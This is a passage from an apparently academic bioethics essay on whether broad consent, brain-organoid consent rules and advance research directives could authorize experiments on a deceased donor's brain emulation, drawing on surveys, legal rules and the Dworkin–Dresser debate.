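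In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation requires consent to be specific, which is hard to reconcile with a single consent to all future research. An explanatory recital leaves some room for scientific research, but Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove (2025), in *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research*, report that the European Data Protection Board rejects consent to unspecified health research, so the consent has to name areas of research. A newer EU regulation limits a researcher's permit to use electronic health data to ten years, extendable by ten more, but neither regulation forbids donors from consenting to indefinite access. In Britain, UK Biobank participants let it use their health records for health-related research "even after my incapacity or death".

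Rothstein and colleagues think this is too long for one consent to last. They describe a healthy 25-year-old who gives a sample and unlimited access to current and future medical records. Years later, the records mention mental illness or domestic violence, and the donor has probably forgotten signing anything. A right to withdraw is little use to people who don't remember they are taking part. Rothstein and colleagues would limit access to future identifiable records to a fixed period, such as five years, and want biobanks to ask donors again from time to time. An emulation would make the problem worse, because the team could record everything it went on to think. When Ruth signed, she had some idea what was in her memory, but she could not know what her emulation's later thoughts would be.

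### Can general consent be informed?

The main defence of broad consent is that donors may not need to hear about each study to make an informed decision. Hansson (2008), in *Ethics and biobanks*, restates his research group's earlier argument for this view. Consent is properly informed if the donor has all the information relevant to their choice, and the essential part of that information is the risks and benefits. If these are much the same across the studies that a bank will support, a general description of them may be enough.

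Mikkelsen and colleagues explain why the risks would be similar from one study to the next. Once Ruth's blood is in the freezer, nothing researchers do to it can injure her. She could be harmed if someone leaked her genetic data, but the chance of that depends mostly on the bank's security and sharing policies, and hardly at all on whether a study concerns diabetes or asthma. A new form for each study would therefore focus on the wrong risks. A bank that asks for consent only once can also put more effort into asking, by having a staff member sit down and talk with each donor.

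Hansson also draws on Kant's view that autonomous people consider how their decisions affect others, including future patients, as well as running their own affairs without interference. Respecting donors' autonomy therefore does not automatically mean asking them about every study. Hansson does not defend blanket consent, since the permission he has in mind covers biomedical research and not use by police or immigration officers.

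Caulfield and Árnason hold that nobody can give informed consent to unspecified research. "The more general the consent is, the less informed it becomes," Árnason writes. Donors may still agree to such research, but on this view it is misleading to call their agreement informed. Hansson replies that these critics beg the question by assuming that donors need to know the details of each study. His reply is fair, but his own argument has a similar weakness, because it works only if donors care about little besides risks and benefits.

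Members of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe in Arizona, gave blood to researchers at Arizona State University for work on diabetes. According to *The moral concerns of biobank donors* (De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2016), the consent was meant to cover any "behavioral/medical" research, and researchers also used the blood to look for genetic causes of schizophrenia. The tribe was offended and angry when it found out, even though the extra research had put nobody in physical danger. That research was arguably within the wording of the consent, just as the memory experiment is arguably within the wording of Ruth's.

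De Vries and colleagues use the term "non-welfare interests" for moral, religious or cultural concerns about how a donation is used. They suggest that the Havasupai would arguably not have been harmed if they had never learned of the schizophrenia research. But the researchers seem to have wronged them either way, with the discovery adding distress. Otherwise a biobank could avoid harming its donors by keeping its work secret. This matters for Ruth, who will never find out how her donation is used.

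### What donors object to

Concerns like these are common. In June 2014, researchers surveyed a nationally representative internet panel in the United States about a fictional biobank that would ask donors once for consent to any study a review committee approved. They contacted 2,654 people and analysed 1,599 responses. Tomlinson and colleagues published the main findings in *JAMA* in 2015, and De Vries and colleagues give the details. At first, 68 per cent were willing to donate. The researchers then asked whether people would still agree if their samples might be used for each of seven purposes.

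| Possible use of the sample | Willing to donate |
|---|---|
| No particular use mentioned | 68% |
| Stem cells with the donor's genetic code | 70.1% |
| Growing human organs in pigs | 64.2% |
| Evolution and origins of ethnic groups | 64.0% |
| Genes that make some people more violent | 58.1% |
| Vaccines against new biological weapons | 56.5% |
| Patents and profits for companies | 55.2% |
| Safer and more effective abortion methods | 49.5% |

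All the differences from the first answer were statistically significant except the one for stem cells. Of the 1,083 people who had agreed at first, 70.4 per cent refused at least one of the uses.

Some of the drop may be due to the wording. Respondents were told in the question about violence that the findings might increase prejudice, and in the one about vaccines that the government might develop its own biological weapons. In a survey of 683 Michigan residents by Tomlinson, Kaplowitz and Faulkner, morally troubling examples also made people less willing to donate, but more than 85 per cent remained willing. So it is hard to say how many real donors would withdraw, but a signature for "any research" doesn't mean that the donor would accept every use.

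Using the same national sample, De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Public's Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent*, found that almost as many people considered study-by-study consent unacceptable (43 per cent) as blanket consent (44 per cent). Fewer people, between 28 and 35 per cent, rejected blanket consent when it came with a warning about moral concerns, a list of uses that donors could exclude, or information about current studies and a chance to withdraw.

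None of these surveys asked about emulation. A literature review, *Public Attitudes toward Biobanking of Human Biological Material for Research Purposes*, reports that people are less eager to donate their brains than their blood or skin. If mentioning abortion research can reduce the number of willing donors by more than a quarter, mentioning that scientists might run a copy of the donor's mind would presumably deter many too, which is a reason to mention it.

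### Safeguards for donors

Defenders of broad consent mostly accept that general information leaves something out, and they propose safeguards to compensate. Mikkelsen and colleagues think that ordinary broad consent informs donors well about risk but does too little to protect their values, especially over many years. Under their alternative, "deep" broad consent, the bank tells donors at the start which core values will guide its decisions. Reviewers then check, separately from any other ethical question, whether each new study falls within what donors agreed to. The bank also keeps donors informed about its work, so that they know enough to use their right to withdraw.

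Such a check depends on the expertise of the people who carry it out. Miranda Montoya, Bravo Chamorro and colleagues (2022), in *A blank check or a global public good*, interviewed 24 members of nine ethics committees in Colombia. Most were worried about consent that did not specify who would use the data and for what. One committee chair said that sometimes only one or two members had expertise on future uses of samples, and sometimes nobody did. The study is small and comes from a country with no national guidance on broad consent, but committees elsewhere probably wouldn't have much expertise on emulations either.

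Even living donors have a limited ability to withdraw. The committee advising HHS recommended telling donors that withdrawing won't stop a study that has already begun using their material, and that a bank may be unable to recall what it has sent elsewhere. Dynamic consent gives donors more control, but frequent requests for consent tire people, and a bank can't tell whether a relative is pressuring someone who answers online.

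*Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI* (Barnes, Aboy and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system that requires less of donors. They give broad consent once, and each sample then gets its own token on a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter. The token lists the sample's past and planned uses, and a language model explains them to curious donors. Donors can change or revoke their consent, but they don't have to do anything more. Jim Stauffer might have learned from a register like this where his mother's body went, but Ruth is dead and could not use one to follow what is done with her brain.

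Tindana and colleagues' proposal is better suited to donors who have died. Drawing on research in Ghana and Kenya, they suggest treating a sample as something donors entrust to an institution. The institution can't do as it likes with the sample, as it could with a gift, because accepting it brings responsibilities to the donor and their community. This arrangement requires nothing further from the donor, but it depends on the institution being trustworthy. Ruth's institute would be looking after her interests while also wanting to run the experiments.

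### From blood to a scan, and from a scan to an emulation

The case for using Ruth's blood under a broad consent relies on four things: the blood feels nothing, the risks of the studies are small and similar, Ruth can withdraw, and a committee protects her interests. People take the first for granted. A brain scan stored on a disk also feels nothing, however many researchers trace its neurons, but it may feel something once the institute runs it. Brain organoids, which are clusters of neural tissue grown from stem cells, raise the same worry.

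Research on the stored scan carries significant risks, because someone might one day learn to read memories in it that Ruth never shared. But these risks are similar from one study to the next and depend mainly on how well the institute guards the file, so Ruth could have understood them from a general description. The risks of experiments on the emulation vary far more. One setting in the memory experiment might make no noticeable difference, while another leaves an instance unable to stop remembering. A speed experiment could put an instance through years of isolation in a day. A general description would have to cover everything from no effect to years of misery, which is too wide a range to be much help to someone deciding whether to sign.

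Mikkelsen and colleagues accept that study-specific consent works well when the main dangers come from what a study does to its participants. By their reasoning, experiments on an emulation should follow the rules for drug trials, not biobanks. The institute might answer that it is only reusing information, which the Common Rule's broad consent covers, but a running emulation may be more than information.

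Ruth can't withdraw from anything now. For the stored scan, this is a real loss, but people who join UK Biobank knowingly accept the same one. Mikkelsen and colleagues require a right to withdraw only while the donor is alive and competent. Ruth's remaining interest is that researchers keep to the purposes she accepted, and written limits can protect that. The emulation, however, might itself want to stop. A biobank usually handles a withdrawal by destroying the sample or leaving it unused. Deleting an emulation that asked to stop could amount to killing it, and storing it indefinitely might be little better. To withdraw safely, the emulation might have to keep running outside the experiment, at the institute's expense.

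For research on the stored scan, an ethics committee can usefully compare each proposed study with what Ruth signed, as the Declaration of Taipei requires. It could approve a study of the wiring of her hippocampus and reject one that had nothing to do with the brain. With that check and tight security, a well-drafted broad consent could reasonably cover decades of research on the scan. The same check would do little to protect the emulation. The committee would discuss whether "cognitive enhancement" includes changing how readily simulated connections strengthen. It might well conclude that this change counts, and approve the experiment without considering what the day would be like for the twenty instances.

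## Does broad consent still hold if the donated tissue might become conscious?

The tube of blood that Ruth gave for diabetes research could end up as living brain tissue. Researchers can reprogram blood or skin cells into stem cells, then grow those into a brain organoid, a small ball of human neurons that organises itself somewhat as a developing brain does. A biobank would often treat this as a use that her broad consent allows. But the case for broad consent rested on the assumption that nothing researchers do to a stored sample can hurt anyone, and that may not hold for brain tissue if it grows complex enough. Organoids are the nearest existing case to Ruth's emulation, and bioethicists have argued for years about what cell donors need to agree to.

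### What brain organoids can and cannot do

Greely (2018), a law professor at Stanford, calls organoids "human brain surrogates". Researchers may not cut up or rewire the brains of living people, so they build substitutes. The closer a substitute comes to a real brain, the more it raises the objections researchers were trying to avoid. Greely mentions a computer version as another surrogate that might be close enough to consciousness to cause concern, and an emulation would be the extreme case.

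Today's neural organoids are nowhere near conscious. The report of the 2025 Asilomar Conference, *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, puts the larger ones at one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee has, against nearly 90 billion in a human brain. They have no blood vessels, so they stop growing at a few millimetres across. But their neurons fire in coordinated patterns, and laboratories have kept some alive for nearly two years. Researchers also join two to four organoids that model different brain regions, and signals pass between them.

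Organoids develop further inside an animal. *The Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Transplantation in Animals* (Kataoka, Gyngell and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which human organoids grew to fill about a third of one hemisphere of a rat's brain. Stimulating the human tissue with light changed the rat's behaviour.

Very few scientists think that any existing organoid is conscious. Organoids lack the connections between the thalamus and the cortex that seem essential to consciousness in mammals, and unless they are transplanted into an animal, they have no senses and no body. The Asilomar participants were less sure about future organoids, partly because honeybees, which have no more neurons than a large organoid, may well be sentient.

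### Why uncertainty about consciousness matters for consent

Kataoka, Gyngell and colleagues (2024) make the fullest argument in *The Donation of Human Biological Material for Brain Organoid Research*. They accept that current organoids almost certainly feel nothing, and ask whether donors' consent will still hold as the tissue becomes more complex.

Brain organoids grown from donated tissue raise two kinds of uncertainty. The first is scientific, because there is no agreed test for consciousness in neural tissue and the leading theories conflict. According to global workspace theory, consciousness requires long-range communication between areas of the cortex, which organoids don't have. According to integrated information theory, it requires only that a system integrate information in the right way, so some organoids might already be conscious. The second uncertainty is moral. If an organoid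 felt pain or could think, existing rules for animals and people would give some guidance. But it might have bare sensations that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and philosophers disagree about whether those matter.

Someone who gave broad consent to unspecified medical research may object to researchers creating a conscious being from her cells, and a general description would not have warned her. Kataoka and colleagues draw here on a 2020 chapter by Greely, who argued that broad consent is not enough for "controversial uses", meaning uses to which some donors are likely to object. For these, he wanted researchers to describe the particular project and get explicit consent, going back to the donor if the cells were already in a bank. In *The Ethics of Experimenting with Human Brain Tissue*, Farahany, Greely and colleagues (2018) suggest that researchers may owe brain donors more openness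 because people connect their brains so closely with their sense of self. They point out that fertility patients who give spare embryos to research already receive a specific assurance that nobody will use the embryos to make a baby.

Researchers seeking project-specific consent can describe the project, but they can't tell the donor whether the tissue will feel anything or how much that would matter. Kataoka and colleagues accept that people have a right to take part in uncertain research, and that some donors could settle the moral question by their own standards. But they think very great uncertainty could still invalidate the consent. This is the weakest part of their argument, because they don't say how much uncertainty is too much, and volunteers can validly join a drug's first human trial when nobody knows how it will affect them.

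Their last step is much stronger, and it applies however well the donor understands the project. A volunteer's consent to ordinary research does much to justify the risks because the volunteer is the one taking them. But an organoid might itself suffer, and the donor has no authority to accept that on its behalf. Kataoka and colleagues compare this with giving cells for transplantation into laboratory animals. The donor's agreement doesn't show that the animals' suffering is justified, so an ethics committee has to examine that question separately. A donor who agrees to research that ignores the animals' welfare becomes complicit in it. The same would be true of organoids that might be conscious, and consent would then serve as an "ethics-wash" for research that nobody had justified.

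They propose that researchers ask donors about each project, explain both kinds of uncertainty, and adopt precautions for the organoids, perhaps modelled on the rules for animal experiments. Those rules require researchers to replace animals where they can, use fewer of them and reduce their suffering. But if the tissue feels nothing, restrictions protect nobody and may delay treatments for people with brain diseases.

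*Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications*, a separate legal review (Kataoka, Lee and Sawai 2024), suggests that protecting the organoid may be a precondition of valid consent. That seems to go too far. A donor who understands a cruel experiment and freely agrees to it has given valid consent, but her consent doesn't make the experiment permissible. A clearer form could therefore have remedied Ruth's ignorance without entitling the institute to hurt someone else.

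### What the law requires and what researchers can manage

British law requires far less than Greely or Kataoka and colleagues do. Jackson (2024), in *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research*, explains that researchers need consent to take tissue from a living person, but that the Human Tissue Act does not treat cell lines as relevant material, because cells that divided in a dish did not come directly from a body. Research on cell lines doesn't need an ethics committee's approval either. Since most organoids come from banked lines, hardly any regulation applies to making them. The act covers neither Ruth's scan nor an organoid, even though the organoid consists of living cells, so in both cases it stops applying before researchers have made anything that might feel.

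Jackson thinks the law may eventually have to protect the tissue as well as the donor. She suggests a limit on how far an organoid may develop, similar to the 14-day limit on growing human embryos, and a specialist committee to monitor the field. She also thinks future donors should be told about organoids when they give broad consent, but she is cautious about contacting past donors, who may be hard to find and may not want to be contacted.

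American researchers have made the practical objection in more detail. *Transparency and ongoing communication with participants in brain organoid research* (Cohn, Doerr and colleagues, 2025) reports the conclusions of 11 specialists who met six times in 2024. They thought it would be unworkable to ask the original donors of every existing cell line for consent again. One team may collect the sample, another make the cell line and a third grow the organoids, and by then the donor's name is no longer attached to the cells. Researchers would lose the cell lines whose donors they couldn't trace, and cell lines are expensive to make. Some members feared that people who often move house or change their phone number would drop out first, leaving research even less representative than it is now.

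The specialists agreed that consent forms for new donors should describe brain organoids if the researchers plan to make them. They disagreed about whether donors should routinely be able to opt out of particular uses, such as transplantation into animals. Some worried that such limits would make samples less useful and be hard to enforce. A panel of seven research participants and caregivers answered the same questions, and all seven wanted the opt-outs.

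Kataoka, Gyngell and colleagues offer a partial answer in their article on transplantation, where they write that researchers could still make many organoids even if only 5 per cent of donors agreed. The point is stronger for emulations, because a custodian can start any number of instances from one scan. A laboratory could do a great deal with a few donors who had agreed to exactly what it planned. It would need more donors to learn whether an enhancement worked in different kinds of brain, but the institute could hardly argue that its research could not continue without using Ruth.

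### What potential donors think

*Japanese attitudes toward cell donation in human brain organoid research* (Kataoka, Koike and Sawai, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on broad consent. It reports an online survey, run through a crowdsourcing service on 8 December 2022, that paid participants 500 yen each and got 326 valid responses from 353 people. Before the survey, 91 per cent had never heard of brain organoids. Everyone first read a short introduction and answered questions about organoids in dishes, in animals and in people.

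In the section on donation, participants read that donors normally receive details of the research and its risks before deciding, and were asked whether they would give cells for organoid research. Later, they read that researchers at some institutions decide how to use donated cells and might make brain organoids from them, and were asked whether they would donate to such an institution.

| Answer | After an explanation of the research | Where researchers decide the use |
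|---|---|---|
| Would donate | 12% | 15% |
| It depends | 64% | 37% |
| Would not donate | 24% | 36% |
| Don't know | Not offered | 13% |

The purpose of the research made a large difference. Only 42 per cent would give cells for basic brain research, but 61 to 70 per cent would for each medical purpose, such as developing treatments or helping their own families. Of the 78 people who had refused in general, at least 44 accepted some purpose when they saw the list.

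Of the 116 people who refused to leave the decision to researchers, 74 gave reasons, often more than one. Thirty-four wanted to know what the research was and what it was for, 22 disliked not knowing how their cells would be used, and 19 did not want researchers to decide for them. Fourteen feared misuse, seven distrusted the researchers or the institution, and four worried about risks to themselves. People who answered "it depends" gave similar reasons, and some also wanted a benefit for themselves or their relatives. The organoid's welfare was not among the main categories of reasons in either group.

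The survey doesn't show that organoids reduce support for broad consent. Every participant heard about organoids, so there was no comparison group, and Kataoka, Koike and Sawai cite another Japanese survey in which only 23.9 per cent preferred broad consent for biobanks in general. Their question also didn't mention any limits on the research or an ethics committee, so it described something closer to blanket consent. Participants knew that nobody would ask for their cells, and the sample had too many graduates and people in their forties to represent Japan. The researchers favour project-specific consent "at least for now", but would also accept broad consent if donors were told about organoids.

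Interviews show more clearly how consciousness affects people's views. For *Breeding brains?* (2020), Haselager, Boers and colleagues interviewed patients and members of the public in the Netherlands. According to Kataoka, Gyngell and colleagues, many of the 28 interviewees were willing to give cells if they received enough information, but moral objections arose when they were asked to imagine conscious organoids. Many opposed organoids with advanced mental abilities, and others opposed any consciousness. They worried about misuse, making humans seem less special and the organoids' welfare. Those who thought organoids mattered more morally also wanted stricter limits on research with their own cells. The sample is tiny, but it shows that someone can sincerely agree to organoid research while assuming that the organoid will never feel anything.

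Support for broad consent varies in studies from elsewhere. In American interviews, all 67 participants accepted it for organoid research with a medical purpose, but they had already donated cells or were the guardians of people who had. *Public perceptions and expectations* (Ravn, Sørensen and colleagues, 2023) describes workshops in Italy, Greece and Denmark where only seven of 51 participants supported it without restrictions. In *Human brain organoids and stakeholders' attitudes*, Inarimori, Kataoka and colleagues (2026) reviewed 13 studies and concluded that consciousness is not people's strongest concern. In one of those studies, Japanese participants worried more about unanticipated risks, commercialisation and reproductive cloning than about consciousness.

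The systematic review *Organoids* (2022) reports that donors were cautious about future uses that included human enhancement, and that some thought nobody should use organoids for enhancement. This bears directly on Ruth's form, because the institute can't assume that a person who gives her brain to help the sick also wants to help make healthy people cleverer.

### From organoids to emulations

Participants at Asilomar identified four things that might trouble donors. Some people who accept other stem cell research might object to brain organoids. Others might allow organoids in a dish but not in an animal's brain. Some might object to biocomputing, the use of living neural tissue to process information, because they see it as creating artificial life or a hybrid of human and machine. Donors might also fear that an organoid would keep their memories or some part of their identity. Participants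 thought that detailed consent to every possible use could become unworkable, while vague consent might not respect donors who would object. They reached no consensus on the best approach.

The fear that an organoid would carry the donor's memories is scientifically implausible. An organoid grown from Ruth's blood would have her genes, but it would start from reprogrammed cells that hold no record of her life, so staff could honestly reassure her. They would have to tell her the opposite about an emulation, because scanning her brain is meant to preserve what she remembers and how she thinks.

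The two uncertainties are also different for an emulation. It would still be uncertain whether software can feel anything. But if a finished emulation does have experiences, they will presumably be much like a person's, so there is little doubt that they matter. Whether bare sensations matter morally would be a question mainly during calibration, when an unfinished emulation might have fragments of feeling but no coherent thoughts. It would then be most like an organoid, and precautions borrowed from animal research might be a reasonable start.

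Kataoka and colleagues' remedy, a well-informed donor plus a committee that looks after the organoid, was designed for something that can't speak for itself. It would not be enough for a finished emulation, which could refuse to take part. A committee can approve an experiment that hurts mice if the expected benefits are large and the researchers keep the suffering to a minimum, but it can't approve an experiment on a competent adult who has refused.

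Their argument about third parties also needs the premise that the emulation is not the donor. An organoid is plainly not the donor, so the donor can't accept risks for it. But if Ruth's emulation is Ruth, the institute could say she accepted the risks for herself. If it isn't, she can't accept risks for it, just as a cell donor can't for an organoid.

Organoid consent mainly protects the donor's values, and Ruth needed that protection too. If the staff had told her about the memory experiment, explained that nobody knew whether the emulation would feel anything, and let her cross out whatever she disliked, she could have prevented her brain from being used for something she found repugnant. But if the emulation can feel, the experiment would also have to be justifiable to it, and Ruth's approval doesn't establish that.

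## What can people authorize for a time when they can no longer decide?

An advance research directive is a document in which a person who can still make decisions says which research they accept for a time when they no longer can. Some people use one to consent to research on themselves during later dementia, when they will still feel what researchers do to them but can no longer weigh it up. People who give blood or skin cells, by contrast, agree to research on something they have parted with. The directive is the closest existing practice to what the institute needs from Ruth's form, because in both cases researchers rely on earlier consent while dealing with a conscious subject.

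### How a directive works

Suppose that at 71 Ruth had early Alzheimer's disease and no cancer. For some years she would probably still understand what a study involved. During that time she could write that she accepts interviews, blood tests and brain scans, refuses experimental drugs, and will put up with a little discomfort in studies that can't help her. She could also name a daughter for researchers to consult. According to *‘It’s not making a decision, it’s prompting the discussions’* (Shepherd, Hood and Wood, 2024), people planning ahead may record general wishes or give what some call advance consent to one particular project.

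In *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients' values and preferences*, Porteri (2018) recommends both written instructions and a named representative. A doctor can tell Ruth roughly where Alzheimer's research is heading, but not what a future trial will involve, so someone who knows her has to judge whether a trial fits what she wrote. The representative is also needed once the study has started. Jongsma and van de Vathorst (2015) point out in *Beyond competence* that people can't ask to leave a study if they have forgotten they are in one.

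The directive has no effect while Ruth has capacity, so researchers who want her in a study have to ask her. Even after she loses capacity, it doesn't enrol her by itself. In *Research Advance Directives*, Hart (2025) contrasts research directives with orders not to resuscitate, which have to be "sovereign" because the patient can no longer say anything when they apply. A research directive is only "supplemental". It supports a patient who is still willing to take part but whose agreement would no longer count as informed consent, and Hart says nobody should use it to compel an unwilling patient.

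### What the rules allow

When a patient has left no directive, the usual international standard is to ask a legal representative for consent. Jongsma and van de Vathorst explain that the law generally limits this consent to studies that might help the patient or that carry minimal risk and burden, because someone else is accepting the risk for the patient.

Until it changed the law in November 2016, Germany prohibited drug research on adults without capacity if the research could benefit only others. It now allows such research if the risk and burden are minimal and the person agreed to it in a directive while they still had capacity. A relative's agreement can't replace the directive. Gieselmann, Gather and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectives on advance research directives from individuals with mild cognitive impairment*, write that lawmakers explicitly gave the person's current preferences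 precedence over the directive. But the law doesn't clearly define minimal risk, and the people interviewed for the study disagreed about whether a blood test was acceptable.

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964), last revised in October 2024, doesn't require a directive. To enrol someone who lacks capacity, researchers must get consent from a legal representative, who should consider the preferences and values the person has expressed. Researchers may include the person only if the research is likely to benefit them or carries minimal risk and burden. If the person can still agree or object, researchers must seek their agreement and should respect a refusal. Sometimes researchers have to enrol patients, such as unconscious ones, without asking anyone. If these patients regain capacity, researchers must ask them as soon as possible whether they consent to stay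 in the study.

Other countries differ mainly on what relatives may do. In the United States, family members can consent if an ethics board has approved the arrangement. In Israel, relatives cannot consent unless they are the patient's legal guardian. Most people with dementia have no guardian, so Cohen-Mansfield considers the rule close to a ban on research into advanced dementia in *Who is informed and who uninformed?* (2019). Under a British trial protocol, *Better Conversations with Primary Progressive Aphasia and other rare dementias*, researchers ask a relative what the participant would have thought about taking part. The protocol also provides for withdrawing anyone with dementia who seems reluctant to join a focus group, even if they don't say so.

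### How many people sign, and how well relatives guess

Few people write advance research directives. For six months in 2000, the NIH Clinical Center, a research hospital, gave every adult inpatient a document explaining them. *Advance research directives* (Heinrichs, 2021) reports that only 11 per cent completed one, and that 13 per cent of those who stated a preference did not want to take part in future research. Gieselmann and colleagues report that nearly half of the participants were open to minimal-risk research that would not benefit them, so unwillingness can't be the whole explanation. Many people may not know about directives, or may prefer to leave the decision to their families. In one study of 149 people with dementia, 82.9 per cent were willing to let a relative decide about future studies. Active help also seems to matter, since 80 per cent of the older people who received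 it in a Canadian trial completed a directive.

Two German interview studies give a better idea of people's reasons. *Motivations for people with cognitive impairment to complete an advance research directive* (Jongsma, Perry and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 24 people aged 45 to 85 who had noticed a decline in their own thinking or had a diagnosis of mild impairment. Most liked the idea of a directive because it let them decide for themselves, and several thought helping others was more important than benefiting personally. Others didn't want to commit in advance to decisions about a situation they had never experienced. Some worried that they would forget what they had agreed to, that research would have moved on, or that they would be unable to withdraw.

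Gieselmann and colleagues interviewed seven people with mild cognitive impairment and six family members, none of whom had heard of research directives before. Most were willing to take part in research to help others, including their own children and grandchildren. The interviewers described a patient who had agreed to research in a directive but was now reluctant to undergo a study procedure. Most interviewees thought the researchers should respect the reluctance, though some suggested asking again later. One relative said that a person with severe dementia still has a will, perhaps different from the one they declared years before.

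Both samples are small and probably over-represent people who are comfortable talking about research. Even so, people who might sign directives seem to see them as a way to volunteer, and they expect that they can change their minds.

Relatives often misjudge what a person would want, which strengthens the case for putting wishes in writing. Hart cites a systematic review in which relatives wrongly predicted patients' treatment choices in a third of cases, and another study in which 62.5 per cent of relatives' judgements reflected what the relatives wanted for the patient. Those figures concern treatment, but *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that close relatives can't accurately predict willingness to join studies either. If Ruth's institute asked her children whether she would have accepted the memory experiment, their answers might reflect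 what they wanted for her rather than what she would have chosen.

### Dworkin and Dresser on the contented patient

The philosophical dispute began with medical treatment, and much of it concerns Margo, a patient with Alzheimer's disease who seemed very happy. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that, while still competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness if she developed Alzheimer's. Philosophers disagree about whether her doctors should then let her die of an illness they could cure.

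Dworkin thought they should follow the document. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (Dworkin, 1986), he argues that the main reason to respect people's choices is that autonomy lets them shape their lives according to their own values. He doesn't think the main reason is that people know best what is good for them, because we also let them do what they themselves think is bad for them, such as smoking. Someone who cares about the shape of her whole life will also care about how it ends, and can control that only by deciding in advance. He calls the authority of these earlier choices precedent autonomy.

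On this view, a person with severe dementia can no longer shape her life, so her present wishes don't have the same authority, although her carers must still look after her interests. Dworkin later distinguished two kinds of interest, as Porteri explains. Experiential interests concern how life feels, such as being comfortable or enjoying music. Critical interests concern what gives a life meaning and coherence, and Dworkin held that they matter much more. Margo's document protects her critical interests, so he thought it should prevail even though she is enjoying herself. He admitted that the consequences could be "austere", since the same reasoning applies to a patient who begs to live.

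Dworkin defends the theory with another example, the most useful one for Ruth's case. A Jehovah's Witness signs a paper refusing blood transfusions even if he later asks for one. After an accident, he is about to die and pleads for blood. Dworkin thinks the doctors should give it to him, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow, because the plea is a fresh exercise of autonomy. Now suppose the accident has also deranged him, and he would be appalled once he recovered. Dworkin says giving him blood would then violate his autonomy, because he is no longer in charge of his own life when he pleads for it. An earlier choice keeps its authority only if the person did not change their mind while competent.

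Rebecca Dresser, a professor of law, argues in *Dworkin on Dementia* (Dresser, 1995) that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive that would hasten death if the patient can still enjoy her life. Porteri describes her standard as the patient's present best interests. A woman may care a great deal about dignity and privacy when she signs a directive but later, as a patient, not care about them at all. Following the directive could then cause her real harm for the sake of values she no longer has.

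Dresser also doubts that people can make these choices well. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (Dresser, 2018), she cites research showing that people tend to overestimate how much illness or injury would reduce their well-being, whereas many who become disabled adapt. Her slides for *Advance Care Planning* add that a binding directive prevents people from revising their preferences in a new situation. Another paper, *Advance decisions in dementia*, argues that people with dementia keep some right to make their own choices because choosing gives them a sense of liberty.

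Porteri sides with Dworkin because she thinks that anyone who writes a directive has shown that they want their critical interests to come first. That seems too strong, because a person might sign one out of fear or because they misunderstand dementia. But Dresser's approach leaves people with little control over a part of their lives that many of them dread. Dworkin concedes that his argument would fail if severe dementia turned the patient into a new person, and Dresser has argued that dementia might do this.

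### From refusing treatment to volunteering for research

Margo's document is a refusal, while a research directive gives researchers permission to do something to the patient that may not help her. In *Advance Directives, Critical Interests, and Dementia Research* (Buller, 2014), the philosopher Tom Buller argues that precedent autonomy covers both kinds of document. He imagines William, who is 77 and has moderate to severe dementia. While he was competent, William often said he wanted to join any trial that might help future patients, even if it involved hardship and risk. With his family's agreement, researchers enrol him in a five-year trial.

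Buller thinks that William had the right to make this decision in advance, because his wish to help others was part of his character and of what gave his life value. In Buller's view, it doesn't matter that William was asking for an intervention rather than refusing one, or that he was acting for other people's benefit rather than his own. Buller's full paper, *Advance consent, critical interests and dementia research*, concludes that a competent person can consent in advance to research with more than minimal risk, as long as the decision fits what they believe gives their life value.

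Jongsma and van de Vathorst also defend research directives, but they disagree with Buller about why directives have authority. They think few people care enough about taking part in research for it to be a critical interest. They also think research differs fundamentally from treatment. Doctors can sometimes treat a patient without consent because the treatment is good for her. Research aims at knowledge, so a possible benefit to her is never enough to justify enrolling her, and she must decide for herself. She can do so in advance through a directive, whether or not research was central to her life. They argue that a directive based on adequate, up-to-date information should cover the same range of risks as ordinary consent.

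They answer Dresser's point about bad forecasts with the example of a tattoo. Nobody knows at 25 whether they will like their tattoo at 65, but the decision to get one is still valid. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because a tattoo is finished on the day the person chooses it, whereas a directive lets other people do something to that person years later. A closer comparison is booking a tattoo for one's 65th birthday, when most tattooists would want to check that the customer still wanted it.

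Jongsma and van de Vathorst distinguish risk, which a person has to assess using information, from burden, which she feels. A competent person can decide in advance which risks to accept, but the burden may turn out to be worse than she expected, and people with dementia can still feel it. If the patient shows signs of suffering more than expected, the researchers should stop the procedure. They may try again later, because her resistance reflects how she feels at that moment and doesn't cancel the values behind her advance directive.

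In practice, this gives Dresser much of what she wants. Dworkin's theory might let researchers continue while William struggled, since he no longer has the capacity to change his mind. Jongsma and van de Vathorst, Hart, and the German lawmakers would not let them, because they all allow a patient without capacity to stop a procedure. The remaining disagreement is about what can authorize a study to start.

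### How much the signer has to know

Like a biobank donor, a person writing a directive usually can't be told about the particular study. She gets a general description instead, which Heinrichs, following Scholten and colleagues, calls type disclosure. Volunteers with capacity normally get token disclosure, which covers the particular study. Heinrichs worries that this creates a double standard, because people writing directives would be told less than anyone else who consents to research. He is unconvinced by the possible defense that the lower standard is a necessary exception.

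Instead he rejects the idea that all consent requires the same fixed list of information. In his account, consent is communication in which one person gives another permission to do something. Both have to understand how it will affect the person who consents, but she doesn't need to understand the procedure in detail. How much she needs to be told depends on the study, its risks, and her relationship with the people asking. A general description can then be enough for a directive, and also for a healthy volunteer who has declined an offer of more detail, so accepting one in a directive isn't a double standard.

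Heinrichs sets demanding conditions for such a directive. It should come out of repeated conversations with a doctor who knows the patient, perhaps using current studies as examples. Since people consent to particular others, someone representing the research institution should take part too. If the patient later shows severe discomfort, researchers should treat it as dissent. Heinrichs acknowledges that his proposal could still make it easier to recruit people who know too little. Whether it does would depend on how seriously institutions took the conversations, and the theory can't guarantee that.

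### Ruth's form as a directive

On these accounts, a directive can authorize research if the person had capacity when she signed it, knew enough about what she was accepting, has since lost capacity, and is not objecting now. The risk must also be within limits, although writers disagree about how strict those should be. The institute could try to present Ruth's form as a directive and check it against these conditions.

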